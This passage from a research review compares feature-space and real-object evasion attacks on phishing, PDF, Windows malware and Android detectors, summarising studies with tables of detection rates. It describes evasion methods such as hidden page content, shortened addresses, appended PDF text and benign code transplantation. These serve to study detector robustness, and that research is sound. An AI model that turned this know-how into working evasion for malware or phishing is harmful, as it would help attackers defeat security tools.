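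## How much evasion survives on real phishing pages and web addresses?

The phishing results of Sheatsley's and Simonetto's groups came from feature vectors. But phishing is one of the few fields where researchers have tested both altered vectors and altered objects on the same detectors. A web page is a text file, so it's easy to edit it and extract its features again. Apruzzese and colleagues ran 12 attacks this way in *SpacePhish*. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022) reported the same experiments in more detail and added 37 changes to the HTML and six to the web address.

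### Three places to make a change

The two papers classify attacks by where the attacker intervenes, which also determines what access the attacker needs:

- **The website.** The attacker edits the page or its address. Every phisher can do this without any access to the detector.
- **The preprocessing step.** The attacker interferes with the features while the detector computes them. This takes write access to the detector, which may still check the features for consistency afterwards.
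- **The model's features.** The attacker overwrites the vector after those checks, just before the classifier reads it. This takes write access deeper inside the detector, and the vector can be one that no page could produce.

The first is a problem-space attack, the second is a constrained feature-space attack, and the third is an unconstrained feature-space attack. An intruder who can overwrite the feature vector could probably overwrite the classifier's verdict too, so the third attack is mainly useful for measuring what feature-space studies report.

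### Results on the same detectors

Yuan and colleagues built 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three algorithms and three feature sets (address only, HTML only, or all 57 features). DeltaPhish, called XPhish above, has 5,511 benign and 1,012 phishing pages. They drew 2,000 benign and 2,000 phishing pages from the much larger Zenodo dataset. They trained each detector 50 times on different random splits and attacked 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught.

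The "blind" page attack shortens the address with a public link shortener. It also adds 50 hidden links to the page or, on Zenodo, rewrites the existing links. The attacker can't query the detector but guesses that it measures address length and the share of links that lead to other sites. The "informed" attacker also knows the thresholds for these two features. For the preprocessing attack, the researchers predicted how such page changes would alter the features and substituted the predicted values. For the last attack, they set most features to the value typical of benign pages.

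The table gives the share of the 100 pages that the 57-feature detectors caught. The last column is an estimate of the overstatement, based on the last attack and whichever page attack worked better.

| Detector (2022) | No attack | Blind page changes | Informed page changes | Preprocessing | Model's features | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaPhish, neural network | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 84 points |
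| DeltaPhish, random forest | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 81 points |
| DeltaPhish, logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 42 points |
| Zenodo, neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 70 points |
| Zenodo, random forest | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 94 points |
| Zenodo, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 33 points |

Feature-space results overstate the success of these page attacks by a very large margin. The gap is smallest for logistic regression, which the simple page changes already evaded in most cases.

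The preprocessing results show that the effect of a page change is hard to predict. For the random forest on Zenodo, the predicted features suggested that detection would fall to 0.21, but it was 0.94 on real pages changed by the informed attacker. For the neural network on the same dataset, the predicted features did not lower detection, but the real pages lowered it to 0.83.

Knowing the thresholds made the attacker less successful on DeltaPhish. The informed attacker added only as many links as the threshold required, probably often fewer than 50. Some page changes made detection more likely. A random forest that used only the address caught 56% of the DeltaPhish pages before the attack and 84% after it, probably because a link-shortening service is one of its warning signs.

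### What the headline figures describe

The abstract of *Multi-SpacePhish* reports a degradation of 3–10% for realistic attacks. This range seems to come from the random forests that used only HTML features, with drops of 3% on Zenodo and 10% on DeltaPhish. The table above includes much larger drops, such as the one from 0.98 to 0.32.

The abstract also describes some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks, with p = 0.22. That p-value comes from the 57-feature random forest on Zenodo under the blind attack. The forest's average detection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but the rate varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.17) that the fall was not statistically significant. The results are also compatible with a true fall of about 8 points, so "immune" is too strong. The neural network on Zenodo also fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but its results varied less, so the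 fall was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

In the third headline result, detection falls from 0.95 to 0 when an attacker combines changes in the problem space and the feature space. This result comes from a random forest that used only the HTML features of DeltaPhish pages. An outsider couldn't carry out the attack as described, because half of it takes place during preprocessing, where making changes requires write access to the detector.

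But the preprocessing change was unnecessary in one of the combinations that reached zero. In that combination, the preprocessing change added a long text and the page change added a large block of hidden content. When Yuan and colleagues tested each change alone, the long text left detection at 0.95, while the hidden content lowered it to 0. An outside attacker who controlled only the page could therefore have achieved the same result against this detector.

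Some of the other preprocessing changes would ruin a real phishing page. One removes the page's forms, including the one that collects the victim's password. This would help an attacker only if they could remove the form from the detector's copy of the page and leave it in the victim's.

### Was the small effect due to realism?

The hidden-content result suggests that the first page attacks did badly because they were poor attacks, not because they had to produce real pages. Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Raze to the Ground*. They used DeltaPhish with the same features and the same three algorithms, and also changed only the page.

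They studied how the 22 HTML features work and designed 14 new page changes to counter them, and used two more based on *SpacePhish*. Eleven of these 16 changes have their full effect the first time, so the attack tries each once and keeps it if it lowers the detector's phishing score. The other five add links or similar elements and can be repeated. In each of five rounds, the attack tries all five and keeps the best one if it gives a new lowest score. The attack therefore needs 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries per page, although the abstract says that 30 are enough.

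The next table compares this attack with the two *SpacePhish* attacks on the HTML. Each detector is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of benign pages.

| Detector (2023, DeltaPhish) | No attack | Blind, 50 links | Informed, links up to the threshold | Search with 36 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, HTML | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Neural network, all features | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
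| Random forest, HTML | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Random forest, all features | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, HTML | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

All three attacks edit real HTML, so realism can't explain the difference in their results. On DeltaPhish, the overstatement falls from 42 to 84 percentage points to about zero when the attacker editing the page has better edits to make and can see the detector's score. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the feature-space attacker in *SpacePhish* had no feedback and the two groups trained their detectors separately. But feedback could hardly have helped that attacker, whose evasion rate was already between 96% and 100%.

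The new attack had both a wider choice of changes and feedback from the detector. *Multi-SpacePhish* helps separate their effects, because it reports results for ten invisible page changes that need no queries. Against the 57-feature random forest on DeltaPhish, which caught 95% of the unaltered pages, the hidden content lowered detection to 4% and another change lowered it to 48%. The other eight left it at 86% or higher, and two of those raised it to 100%. An attacker who picked one of the ten at random would have faced an average detection rate of 81%.

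So an effective change was available without any search, but an attacker without feedback had little way of knowing which change it was. The attacker could not have relied on results from another dataset either, because encoding the whole page made the HTML-only detectors catch every phishing page on DeltaPhish and none on Zenodo.

Detectors built by someone else varied just as much. In 2022, an annual competition in evading security classifiers provided eight phishing detectors that read only HTML and ten pages to disguise. Yuan and colleagues first added their 50 hidden links to each page, which lowered the detectors' confidence by an average of only 3.4%. When they tried the hidden content in December 2022, two detectors' average confidence that the pages were phishing fell from about 0.9 to 0.02, and two others' fell to about 0.5. The remaining four detectors' confidence didn't change,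 but a different modification lowered one's from 0.82 to 0.09.

### How realistic is the stronger attack?

A phisher may not be able to get the feedback that the 2023 attack needs. Yuan and colleagues note that someone who spreads a link on social media doesn't know which detector the victims' devices run or what score it gives. They also cite a 2016 attack on Google's phishing filter that took more than 24 hours of queries. Montaruli and colleagues reply that attackers can query some detectors through public services such as VirusTotal, which scans files and addresses with many security products. Where such access exists, needing 36 queries per page is hardly an obstacle.

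The attacker also needs to know roughly what the detector measures. Montaruli and colleagues call their attack black-box, but they designed the page changes around the features of the detectors they attacked. They justify this by noting that many published detectors use similar features. They leave tests on commercial detectors and detectors that use other kinds of features to future work.

Some of the changes might not work against a more careful detector. Several replace a suspicious element with a harmless one and use a script to restore the original when the page loads, which works because the feature extractor reads the HTML without running its scripts. Yuan and colleagues designed their own extractor this way because users won't wait several seconds for a check. A detector that examined the page after loading would find the restored elements, and one that followed redirects would find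 the full address behind a shortened one. The added hidden links would remain after loading, so the attack might keep part of its effect.

Montaruli and colleagues argue that the page looks and behaves as before because of how each change works. They report no separate test of the finished pages.

### When the address protects the detector

All six detectors in the 2023 study failed, including the three that also used address features. Montaruli and colleagues conclude that address features add little robustness. This may be true only of datasets like DeltaPhish, which its creators collected to study phishing pages on compromised websites. A phishing page hidden on a legitimate site shares that site's address, so the address is little help in detecting it. Detectors that used only the address caught between 24% and 55% of the phishing pages in DeltaPhish, but between 95% and 98% of those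 in Zenodo.

On Zenodo, the hidden content lowered the HTML-only random forest's detection rate from 90% to 3%. The random forest with all 57 features still caught 96% of the same pages. Even directly overwriting most of the HTML features left its detection rate at 92%, so a search over page changes probably wouldn't lower it much.

To evade that detector, an attacker has to change the address features, and for these the overstatement remains large. Overwriting them lowered detection on Zenodo to 0.51 for the neural network, 0.07 for the random forest and 0.00 for logistic regression. Shortening the real address left detection at 0.80 or above for all three, so the overstatement is roughly 42 to 93 points. After misspelling or splitting of the domain name, the same detectors still caught at least 95% of the pages, and often all of them. However, nobody used feedback to search for better addresses,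 and that kind of search is what made the HTML attacks more successful.

Changing a page's address can weaken even a detector that uses only HTML features, because some of those features depend on the address, such as whether the page title contains the site's name. When Yuan and colleagues altered the domain names of Zenodo pages, the HTML-only neural network's detection rate fell from 0.86 to about 0.50. A feature-space attack that overwrote the address features had no effect on this detector, which doesn't use them.

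### Addresses that an attacker could buy

When a detector reads only the web address, an attacker has to change only a short piece of text and can use any valid address that nobody else owns. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) rebuilt 41 detectors from earlier studies and tested them on new addresses, which they made by changing the domain name, the path after it, or the ending (such as .com).

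The attack succeeded 66% of the time on average when the addresses imitated famous companies such as Netflix and Google, and 85% of the time for less popular ones. Generating an address took 23 milliseconds. Sabir and colleagues also checked whether the addresses were available to register and at what price, and found a median of $11.99 a year. An ordinary phisher could afford that, and the attack needs neither access to the detector nor feedback from it.

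These rates are much higher than the results for misspelled addresses on Zenodo. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues altered addresses that were already phishing addresses, while Sabir and colleagues describe altering the address of the company being imitated. A slightly altered legitimate address keeps most of its original features. Starting from a legitimate address also means that the 66% and 85% may not be evasion rates in the usual sense, because there was no original phishing address that the detector had caught.

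Sabir and colleagues found that Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal didn't flag the new addresses either. This is weaker evidence, since an address that is still for sale has no phishing page behind it and nobody has had a reason to report it. A detector that checks a domain's age would also have an advantage over one that reads only the text, because it could tell that an address was newly registered.

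The study shows that real addresses can evade many detectors. None of its four research questions involves comparing these addresses with a feature-space attack, so the study doesn't establish how much a feature-space result would have overstated or understated that evasion.

### Which feature changes could a page owner make?

*Feature Importance Guided Attack* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) presents a purely feature-space attack on phishing detectors. Yuan and colleagues list it both among attacks that change vectors and among those that assume detailed knowledge of the detector, such as which features matter most to it. Whether a phisher could carry out such an attack depends on which features matter most. The 57 features in *SpacePhish* include some that a page owner controls completely and some that outside services determine.

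| Feature | Could a page owner change it? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Share of links to other sites | Yes, by editing the page | Several other link features change too |
| Site's name in the page title | Yes, by editing the title | Victims may notice, unless a script restores the old title |
| Length of the address | Yes, by using another address | The detector may treat a shortened address as suspicious |
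| Age of the domain | Only by waiting or obtaining an older domain | Takes time or money |
| Page rank | Not directly | An outside service calculates it |

Even when a page's owner controls two features, they can't always change one without changing the other. Suppose a page has 10 links to other sites and 10 to its own. The share of outside links is 50%, and the detector considers anything below 15% normal. Adding 47 internal links lowers the share to 14.9% (10 of 67). But it also raises another feature, the share of links that are of the more common kind, from 0.50 (10 of 20) to 0.85 (57 of 67). In their preprocessing attack, Yuan and colleagues treated a high value of this second feature as a side effect that makes a page look more like phishing. A feature-space attack could set both features to their most benign values, even though no page with those outside links could have both.

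Side effects like this did not prevent evasion on DeltaPhish. Overwriting the HTML features lowered detection by the 57-feature models to 0.01 or less, and the page search of Montaruli and colleagues lowered it to 0.00. The real pages could evade the detectors without matching the overwritten vectors.

### Detectors based on language models

The detectors in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and those in the page experiments all rely on hand-designed features. *PhishLang* instead classifies pages with MobileBERT, a small language model. Its developers tested it with changes to the page's source code that keep the layout intact, because they expect attackers to prefer methods that work against many detectors.

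The complete evasion in the 2023 study may not carry over to a language-model detector, because most of the page changes in that study target one hand-designed feature or a small group of them. A language model has no fixed threshold for the share of outside links, for example. It may have other weaknesses, but a fixed list of page changes could easily miss them, just as most of the ten invisible changes missed the random forest's weaknesses. A fair test would use the language model's own scores to search for effective changes. The 2026 phishing experiments of Rajhans and Khawarev don't show whether the evasion carries over, because their detectors were not language models.

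## How much evasion survives when PDF and Windows malware must be rebuilt?

A browser will display almost any HTML, so editing a phishing page rarely breaks it. PDF files and Windows programs break more easily, because the software that reads them needs certain items at certain positions in the file. An attack on a PDF or Windows malware detector can therefore fail because the rebuilt file lacks the features the attacker wanted, or because the attacker finds no working variant that evades detection.

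### What the formats allow

A PDF file consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, and a table that lists where each one starts. A PDF reader uses this table to find the objects. A Windows program starts with headers, which the operating system uses to load the rest of the file. The rest is divided into sections for code, data and other content.

PDF files and Windows programs can both hold content that has no effect when someone opens the file. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) lists several places for it in Windows programs, including parts of a header kept only for compatibility with the MS-DOS operating system, gaps between sections, and the end of the file. Changing bytes in these places is easy, but removing content is much harder. For example, an attacker can add functions to the list that a program imports from Windows, but the program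 would break if the attacker deleted one that it calls.

Ling and colleagues require a rebuilt Windows file to keep the original's format, ability to run and malicious behaviour. A file can follow the format and still crash, or run normally without doing any harm.

One edit can also produce the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues described. PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDFs, counts the lower-case letters in the author's name. Adding letters makes both the name and the file longer, which changes the relative position of every form in the file because PDFrate measures position as a fraction of file size.

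### What the attack requested and what it got

The 2014 case study *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, by Šrndić and Laskov, examines PDFrate, a detector that computes 202 features by searching a file's raw text for patterns. PDFrate's score is the percentage of trees in a 1,000-tree random forest that vote "malicious".

Šrndić and Laskov knew the definitions of 135 features and could change 68 of them directly. They could raise or lower 35 of these, but only raise the other 33. They made these changes by adding text that PDFrate reads but PDF readers skip. For each attack, they calculated a complete feature vector and then tried to build a file that matched it. The table shows part of the result for one malicious file.

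| Feature | Original file | Requested | Finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Font keywords | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| End-of-object keywords | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total pixels in images | 0 | 0 | 813,898 |
| Relative position of the first form | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The requested vector was impossible because it included a negative file size. It also specified an author's name of length 0 that contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The finished name had all 11 characters. The JavaScript count stayed at 3 because the attack could only raise it. The form stayed about 192 bytes from the start of the file, but the file grew almost tenfold, so the form's relative position fell from 192/2,726 to 192/26,782.

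Šrndić and Laskov changed one feature at a time, without trying to work out these dependencies in advance. They skipped values outside the range they had seen in other files and hoped the result would be close enough. Across the 100 files they attacked, almost as many features changed unintentionally as on purpose.

### How the finished files scored

The 100 malicious files came from PDFrate's own training data, which made evasion harder. Before the attack, 97 of them scored 100%.

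The study tested two attacks, neither of which used feedback from PDFrate. The mimicry attack copies the features of a benign PDF as far as possible. The attacker repeats this with 30 different benign PDFs and submits the finished file that a classifier on their own computer scores as most benign. The gradient attack lowers the score that a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, gives the file, while keeping the file's features close to those of known benign files.

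The table gives approximate median scores for five of the six combinations of attack and knowledge. The attacker always knows the features described above.

| What else the attacker knows | Attack | Attacker's own random forest | PDFrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mimicry | – | 42% |
| Nothing | Gradient | – | 34% |
| The algorithm | Mimicry | 18% | 37% |
| The training data | Gradient | – | 29% |
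| The algorithm and the training data | Mimicry | 29% | 28% |

The difference between 18% and 37% arose because the attacker's forest was trained on different PDFs from PDFrate, which made the attack look more successful than it was. Rebuilding the files doesn't explain the difference, since both classifiers scored the same finished files. When the attacker's forest was trained on PDFrate's training data, the two medians almost matched, even though the forest lacked a third of the features.

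The gradient attack moved every sample well into the benign region of the support vector machine, but PDFrate still gave the resulting files median scores of 29% and 34%. Šrndić and Laskov attribute the imperfect evasion to disagreement between the two classifiers. The classifiers disagree about some files regardless of rebuilding, so the difference doesn't measure rebuilding loss alone.

PDFrate has no official threshold for calling a file malicious. At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have evaded detection in every case except mimicry with knowledge of only the features, where at least half would have. At 25%, PDFrate would have caught more than half of the files in every row of the table, but with more false alarms.

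Šrndić and Laskov submitted every file to Wepawet, a service that analyses malicious documents, before and after the changes, and found that all the exploits still worked, so no files had to be dropped from the total. However, they acknowledge that the added text is trivial to detect for someone who knows what to look for. The attack also relies on a weakness in how PDFrate reads files, because a detector that located objects the way a PDF reader does would never process the added text.

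### One attack on vectors and on files

The study's clearest measurement of how much evasion is lost in rebuilding uses an older attack. In 2012, PDFrate's creators, Smutz and Stavrou, tested the detector by overwriting its most important features with random values typical of benign files. They changed only the feature vectors, and accuracy fell severely.

Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack on their own copy of the detector, changing one feature at first and eventually the ten most important. They then built files for the same vectors. The vectors lowered accuracy slightly more than in the original test, but the files were ineffective. Changing one or two features had some effect on the files' success, but changing more made the attack less effective. The feature-space result therefore overstated this attack's success by nearly the entire effect it measured.

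The files were less successful for two reasons. First, the attacker controlled only five of the ten features and could only increase them. Two of those five count JavaScript keywords, which an attacker would often want to reduce, as in the example file above. Second, each further change unintentionally altered other features. Šrndić and Laskov write that these side effects pushed the files towards the benign class, but that would have helped the attack, so they presumably mean the malicious class.

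The mimicry attack also produced real files, and these still brought PDFrate's median score down to 28%. The attack spread its changes over dozens of features that the attacker could control, whereas the older attack relied on ten features chosen for their importance to the detector. As with phishing pages, a large overstatement for one attack can disappear when the attacker uses methods better suited to real objects.

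### Why raw-byte detectors are easier to match

Some Windows detectors have no hand-designed features. MalConv, a neural network that many attack studies target, reads a program's bytes directly. It first replaces each byte with a short list of numbers called an embedding. Each of the 256 possible byte values has its own embedding, so an embedding is easy to convert back into a byte.

Demetrio and colleagues describe the conversion from an attack vector to a file as

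t* = argmin ‖x* − φ(h(z, t))‖².

Here z is the original program, t holds the values of the bytes the attacker may change, h produces the changed program, φ is the feature mapping, and x* is the target feature vector. The formula selects the working program whose features are closest to x*.

With PDFrate's features, this search is difficult because every change affects several features. With byte embeddings, the squared distance is a sum with one term per byte, so the attacker can choose each byte independently by comparing 256 distances. For 50 bytes, that takes 12,800 comparisons instead of a search through more than 10¹²⁰ combinations.

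A small error remains when the attacker converts embeddings back to bytes. In an example from the paper, byte 0 has the embedding (1, 2) and byte 1 has (1, 5). If an attack moves byte 0 to (1, 4.5), no byte has that embedding, so the attacker writes byte 1, which is the nearest. The finished file may score slightly worse for the attacker than the vector did, and a few such errors could undo a narrow evasion. Many attacks reduce this risk by alternating between small changes to the embeddings and conversion back to bytes, so that each step starts from a real file.

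The gap between feature-space and real evasion is narrow only if the feature-space attack changes the same bytes that a real attacker could. An attack that altered the embeddings of the program's code could also evade MalConv, but the corresponding file would probably crash. The gap also depends on which layer of the network the researcher attacks. MalConv later condenses the whole file into a vector of 128 numbers, and a vector altered at that stage may not correspond to any program. *Phantomware* creates such vectors as training data and calls them "phantoms" for that reason.

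An attack that is easy to convert into a real file may still fail to evade a detector. Demetrio and colleagues found that all the attacks they tested worked well against MalConv, but only those that moved parts of the file to make room for new content worked well against another byte-reading network. They suggest that the second network was more robust because it keeps information about where patterns occur, while MalConv keeps only the strongest responses from anywhere in the file. Against most of the detectors, their new attacks had to change only about 2% of the bytes.

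They also tested a detector with 2,381 hand-designed features, including imports and statistics about byte values. For such detectors they recommend changing the file, reading the score and trying again. This avoids the conversion problem but leaves no feature-space prediction to compare with the result.

### When no variant evades

Even when conversion is easy, an attack may find no evading variant of a particular file. *Phantomware* offers both a proof and an experiment on this kind of attrition. The proof defines the set of successful variants of a malware file m as

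E(m, D) = {m′ ∈ V(m) : D(m′) = 0},

where V(m) contains every variant that still works and D(m′) = 0 means that the detector labels the variant benign. E(m, D) is empty if the detector catches every working variant.

The paper also argues that no fixed number of iterations is enough for every combination of file, detector and attack. This follows from the case where a file has no evading variant, because an attack could then run forever. The paper adds that the search may take arbitrarily long even when an evading variant exists, but doesn't work out an example.

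The proof therefore shows little more than that the set of solutions can be empty. A useless detector that labels every file malicious is enough to prove this. The proof can't show how often the set is empty for a useful detector. It also doesn't show that real files are harder to attack than feature vectors, since a constrained feature-space attack can also have no solutions.

The experiment is more informative. It ran 11 attacks against MalConv using 285 Windows malware files from 2019 and 2020, five from each of 57 families. Gradient attacks ran for 15 iterations, and genetic attacks, which recombine pieces of benign programs, ran for 80. All the attacks continued after their first success to collect more variants. The table shows seven of the attacks and the combined result.

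| What the attack changed | Search | Evading variants | Files with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected header fields | Gradient | 9 | 2% |
| Unused header bytes | Gradient | 148 | 33% |
| New space in the header | Gradient | 272 | 56% |
| New space before a section | Gradient | 144 | 41% |
| New space before a section | Genetic | 2,443 | 96.5% |
| End of the file | Genetic | 677 | 45% |
| List of imported functions | Genetic | 288 | 21% |
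| All 11 attacks | Both | 4,336 | 98.3% |

Most of the 11 attacks failed on many of the 285 files, but at least one attack succeeded on all but about five. If the variants still work as malware, then at least 98.3% of the files had an evading variant. Most of the failures came from weak attacks, and a longer search might have succeeded on some of the remaining files.

For example, the two attacks that add space before a section make similar changes to the file, but the gradient attack succeeded on 41% of files and the genetic attack on 96.5%, even though the gradient attack used full knowledge of the detector. The genetic attack ran for more iterations and inserted content from benign programs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

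*Phantomware* understates the attacks' combined output. It reports that together they produced an average of 1.383 variants per file, but that is the average for each attack, and the combined average is about 15. It also says that three attacks found a variant for every file, but its table shows that none did. This second mistake seems to come from assuming that an average above one means every file had at least one variant. The attack on imported functions averaged 1.01 variants per file, but 79% of the files had none.

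The experiment has no matching feature-space attack, so it doesn't directly measure the overstatement. But a feature-space evasion rate can't exceed 100%, so the overstatement is at most 1.7 percentage points relative to all 11 attacks combined and at most 3.5 points relative to the strongest attack alone. Both limits assume that the variants work and that MalConv detected all 285 files before the attacks. The second assumption is probably close to true, because MalConv had trained on these files.

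### Files that might not run

The first assumption is less certain because nobody ran the variants. *Phantomware* needed them only as training data, and the paper acknowledges that a test in an isolated environment would have removed some. If all the evading variants were broken for one file in ten, the evasion rate would fall from 98.3% to about 88%, and the upper limit on the overstatement would rise from 1.7 to about 12 percentage points.

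Having 15 variants per file gives an attacker some protection against broken ones, but less than it may seem, because the variants from one attack all change the same part of the program. If a program can't tolerate a change there, all of those variants will probably fail.

Demetrio and colleagues used changes designed to preserve a program's behaviour. They checked the methods in a Windows virtual machine during development, but did not run all the samples. Of the 104 malware files from 2018 in their test set, 46 were packed, meaning that the real code is compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Packed programs may be more sensitive to changes in layout, so a method that works on a few ordinary programs could still break some packed ones.

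They also point out a risk in an earlier attack that makes the program start at a new location and then jump back to its original code. If Windows loads the program at an unexpected address, the jump can land in the wrong place and crash the program. The modified files were never run, so the attack's evasion rate could include programs that no longer start. AIMED, which uses the same set of changes, runs each new variant in an isolated environment and can discard those that fail.

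## When do real attacks succeed more often than the feature-space model predicted?

The changes that kept a file valid worked against the attacker in the PDF experiments, but such changes can also help a real object evade a detector that would have caught the planned feature vector. The best evidence that they can help comes from Android malware, where researchers have counted how many features a real change alters.

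### How a side effect can help

In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, the finished object's vector is x + δ + η (the original vector, the intended change and the side effects). DREBIN, with its weights w, therefore gives it the score

h(x + δ + η) = h(x) + w·δ + w·η.

The attacker chooses δ to make w·δ negative. But η depends on what keeps the object valid, not on the detector's weights, so w·η can be positive or negative.

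Suppose an app has a score of 1.0, where a positive score means malicious. The attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −0.8, which would lower the score to 0.2. Two pieces of code contain this feature, and each also adds two other features.

| What the attacker adds | Side effects | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted feature alone, in the vector | None | 0.2 | Detected |
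| Code A | −0.5 and +0.1 | −0.2 | Evades |
| Code B | +0.4 and +0.1 | 0.7 | Detected |

A feature-space study that allowed only this one change would record a failed attack, but an attacker who used code A would succeed.

The same code can also have different effects in different apps, because adding a feature that an app already has does not change DREBIN's binary vector. If a second app also scored 1.0 but already had the feature worth −0.5, code A would lower its score only to 0.3, and the detector would catch it.

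An attacker who can measure side effects will choose code whose side effects help evade the classifier. The side effects in finished apps therefore tend to help the attacker, even if side effects in general are as likely to hurt as to help. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attacker who doesn't measure them. This attacker is allowed only one change and removes the feature that seems to raise the classifier's score most, but the removal also adds a feature whose positive weight cancels the gain. Another change, which looked less useful, would have lowered the score by 0.5.

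Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate side effects exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues disagree in the case of DREBIN, whose features are mostly strings. They found that simple string matching was enough to identify which features each of their changes would add or remove.

Side effects also matter less the farther the planned vector is from the decision boundary. A low-confidence attack stops as soon as the score is benign, so a small side effect can tip the result either way. A high-confidence attack continues well past that point, so most side effects change only the margin.

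### The Android transplantation experiment

Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They trained two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, on a random two-thirds of the apps and tested them on the rest. Sec-SVM is a hardened 2017 version of DREBIN that uses the same kind of features but limits the size of every weight, so no single feature can change the score very much.

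The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of them and missed 10%, while Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught 4,108 and missed 31%. The researchers attacked each detector using only the apps it had caught.

The attacker knew the detector's weights and copied code from benign apps into the malware where it would never run. To estimate the side effects, the researchers put each piece of code into a nearly empty app and extracted the features. They discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall, and added others until the predicted score was low enough.

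| Detector and attack | Apps attacked | Finished without tool errors | Finished apps that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% figure excludes the apps lost to tool errors, which were probably not a random sample. The tool failed more often in settings that required adding more features, so the apps hardest to disguise may also have been the most likely to drop out.

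The low-confidence results are still informative about side effects. Many of these apps may have been predicted to be only just benign, so a few unforeseen features could have pushed them back over the boundary, but this didn't happen to any of the finished apps.

In an extended journal version of the study, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) also evaded DREBIN and its hardened version. They used a different dataset, with 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, so their figures can't be combined with those above.

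### How many features one piece of code adds

Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, found that the pieces of code most effective against DREBIN added an average of 18.5 features each (median 19). The average app in the dataset had about 50 features, so a single insertion could increase that number by more than a third.

The most effective insertion, applied unchanged to 4,503 malware samples that DREBIN had caught, let 98% of them evade detection. A second insertion brought this to 100%. Pendlebury also tried 1,000 random sequences of insertions, and after five insertions the median sequence let more than 90% of the samples evade. The sequences were only partly random, because all 1,395 available pieces came from a search for benign-looking features. That search must also have relied mostly on the measured feature vectors, since building an app for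 every combination would have taken far too long.

Scano and colleagues measured side effects directly. They reran the low-confidence attack of Pierazzi and colleagues on malware from 2018, with detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017. At first the published code could build only 4 of 100 apps for DREBIN and none for Sec-SVM, because the inserted code was incompatible with the rewriting tool. After they fixed this, the attack always succeeded, and they compared the predicted feature changes with the actual changes in the finished apps.

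| Average number of features changed | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Transplantation, as the attack counted them | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Transplantation, in the finished app | 20.7 | 26.6 |

The attack did not count about 16 features per app for DREBIN and 13 for Sec-SVM. According to Scano and colleagues, it counted the features in the copied code but not those the tool added when importing the code's dependencies. This is surprising, because testing each piece in a nearly empty app should have revealed many of these dependencies.

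Scano and colleagues treat the extra features as a drawback, since the attack changes far more than it needs to, but those features did not reduce evasion in this test. Either they had little weight, or they lowered the score on balance, or the apps were far enough on the benign side of the decision boundary to stay there anyway. It's impossible to tell which from feature counts alone, because a feature may have a weight near zero.

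### Why counting features overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness

Earlier tests of Sec-SVM measured an attacker's effort by the number of features changed. If no weight is larger than k in magnitude, an attacker must change more than s/k features to bring a score of s below zero. With s = 1 and k = 0.2, the attacker needs to change at least six features. Without this limit, changing one feature with a weight of −1.1 would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues used a similar limit (their paper gives k as both 0.2 and 0.25).

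By this measure, Sec-SVM makes the attack in the example six times as hard. But the attacker adds code, and one piece of code can add several features at once. Suppose one piece adds 19 features, 12 with a weight of −0.15 and seven with a weight of +0.1. Together they change the score by −1.8 + 0.7 = −1.1, so a single insertion evades Sec-SVM even though every weight is below the limit.

Pierazzi and colleagues found that the apps that evaded Sec-SVM had more added features than those that evaded DREBIN. The two groups differed little in size, code complexity and numbers of permissions and function calls, and most of the apps stayed within the usual range for benign apps. The researchers therefore concluded that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

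Measurements from 2026 support this. In feature space, evading Sec-SVM took about six times as many changes as evading DREBIN (6.2 against 1.0), but in the finished apps it took only 1.3 times as many (26.6 against 20.7). The two attacks weren't fully matched, because the feature-space attack could remove features and the transplantation attack could only add them. Still, Sec-SVM's apparent advantage mostly disappears when the attack adds features in groups.

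Sec-SVM did make the attack somewhat harder in the original experiment. In the low-confidence setting, 19.6% of apps were lost to tool errors for Sec-SVM, compared with 10.5% for DREBIN, although a better tool might reduce these losses.

### Three causes of understatement

A feature-space result can understate a real attack's success because of helpful side effects, an artificially small budget or a weak optimizer. These causes are easy to confuse, and the example with code A shows how they are related.

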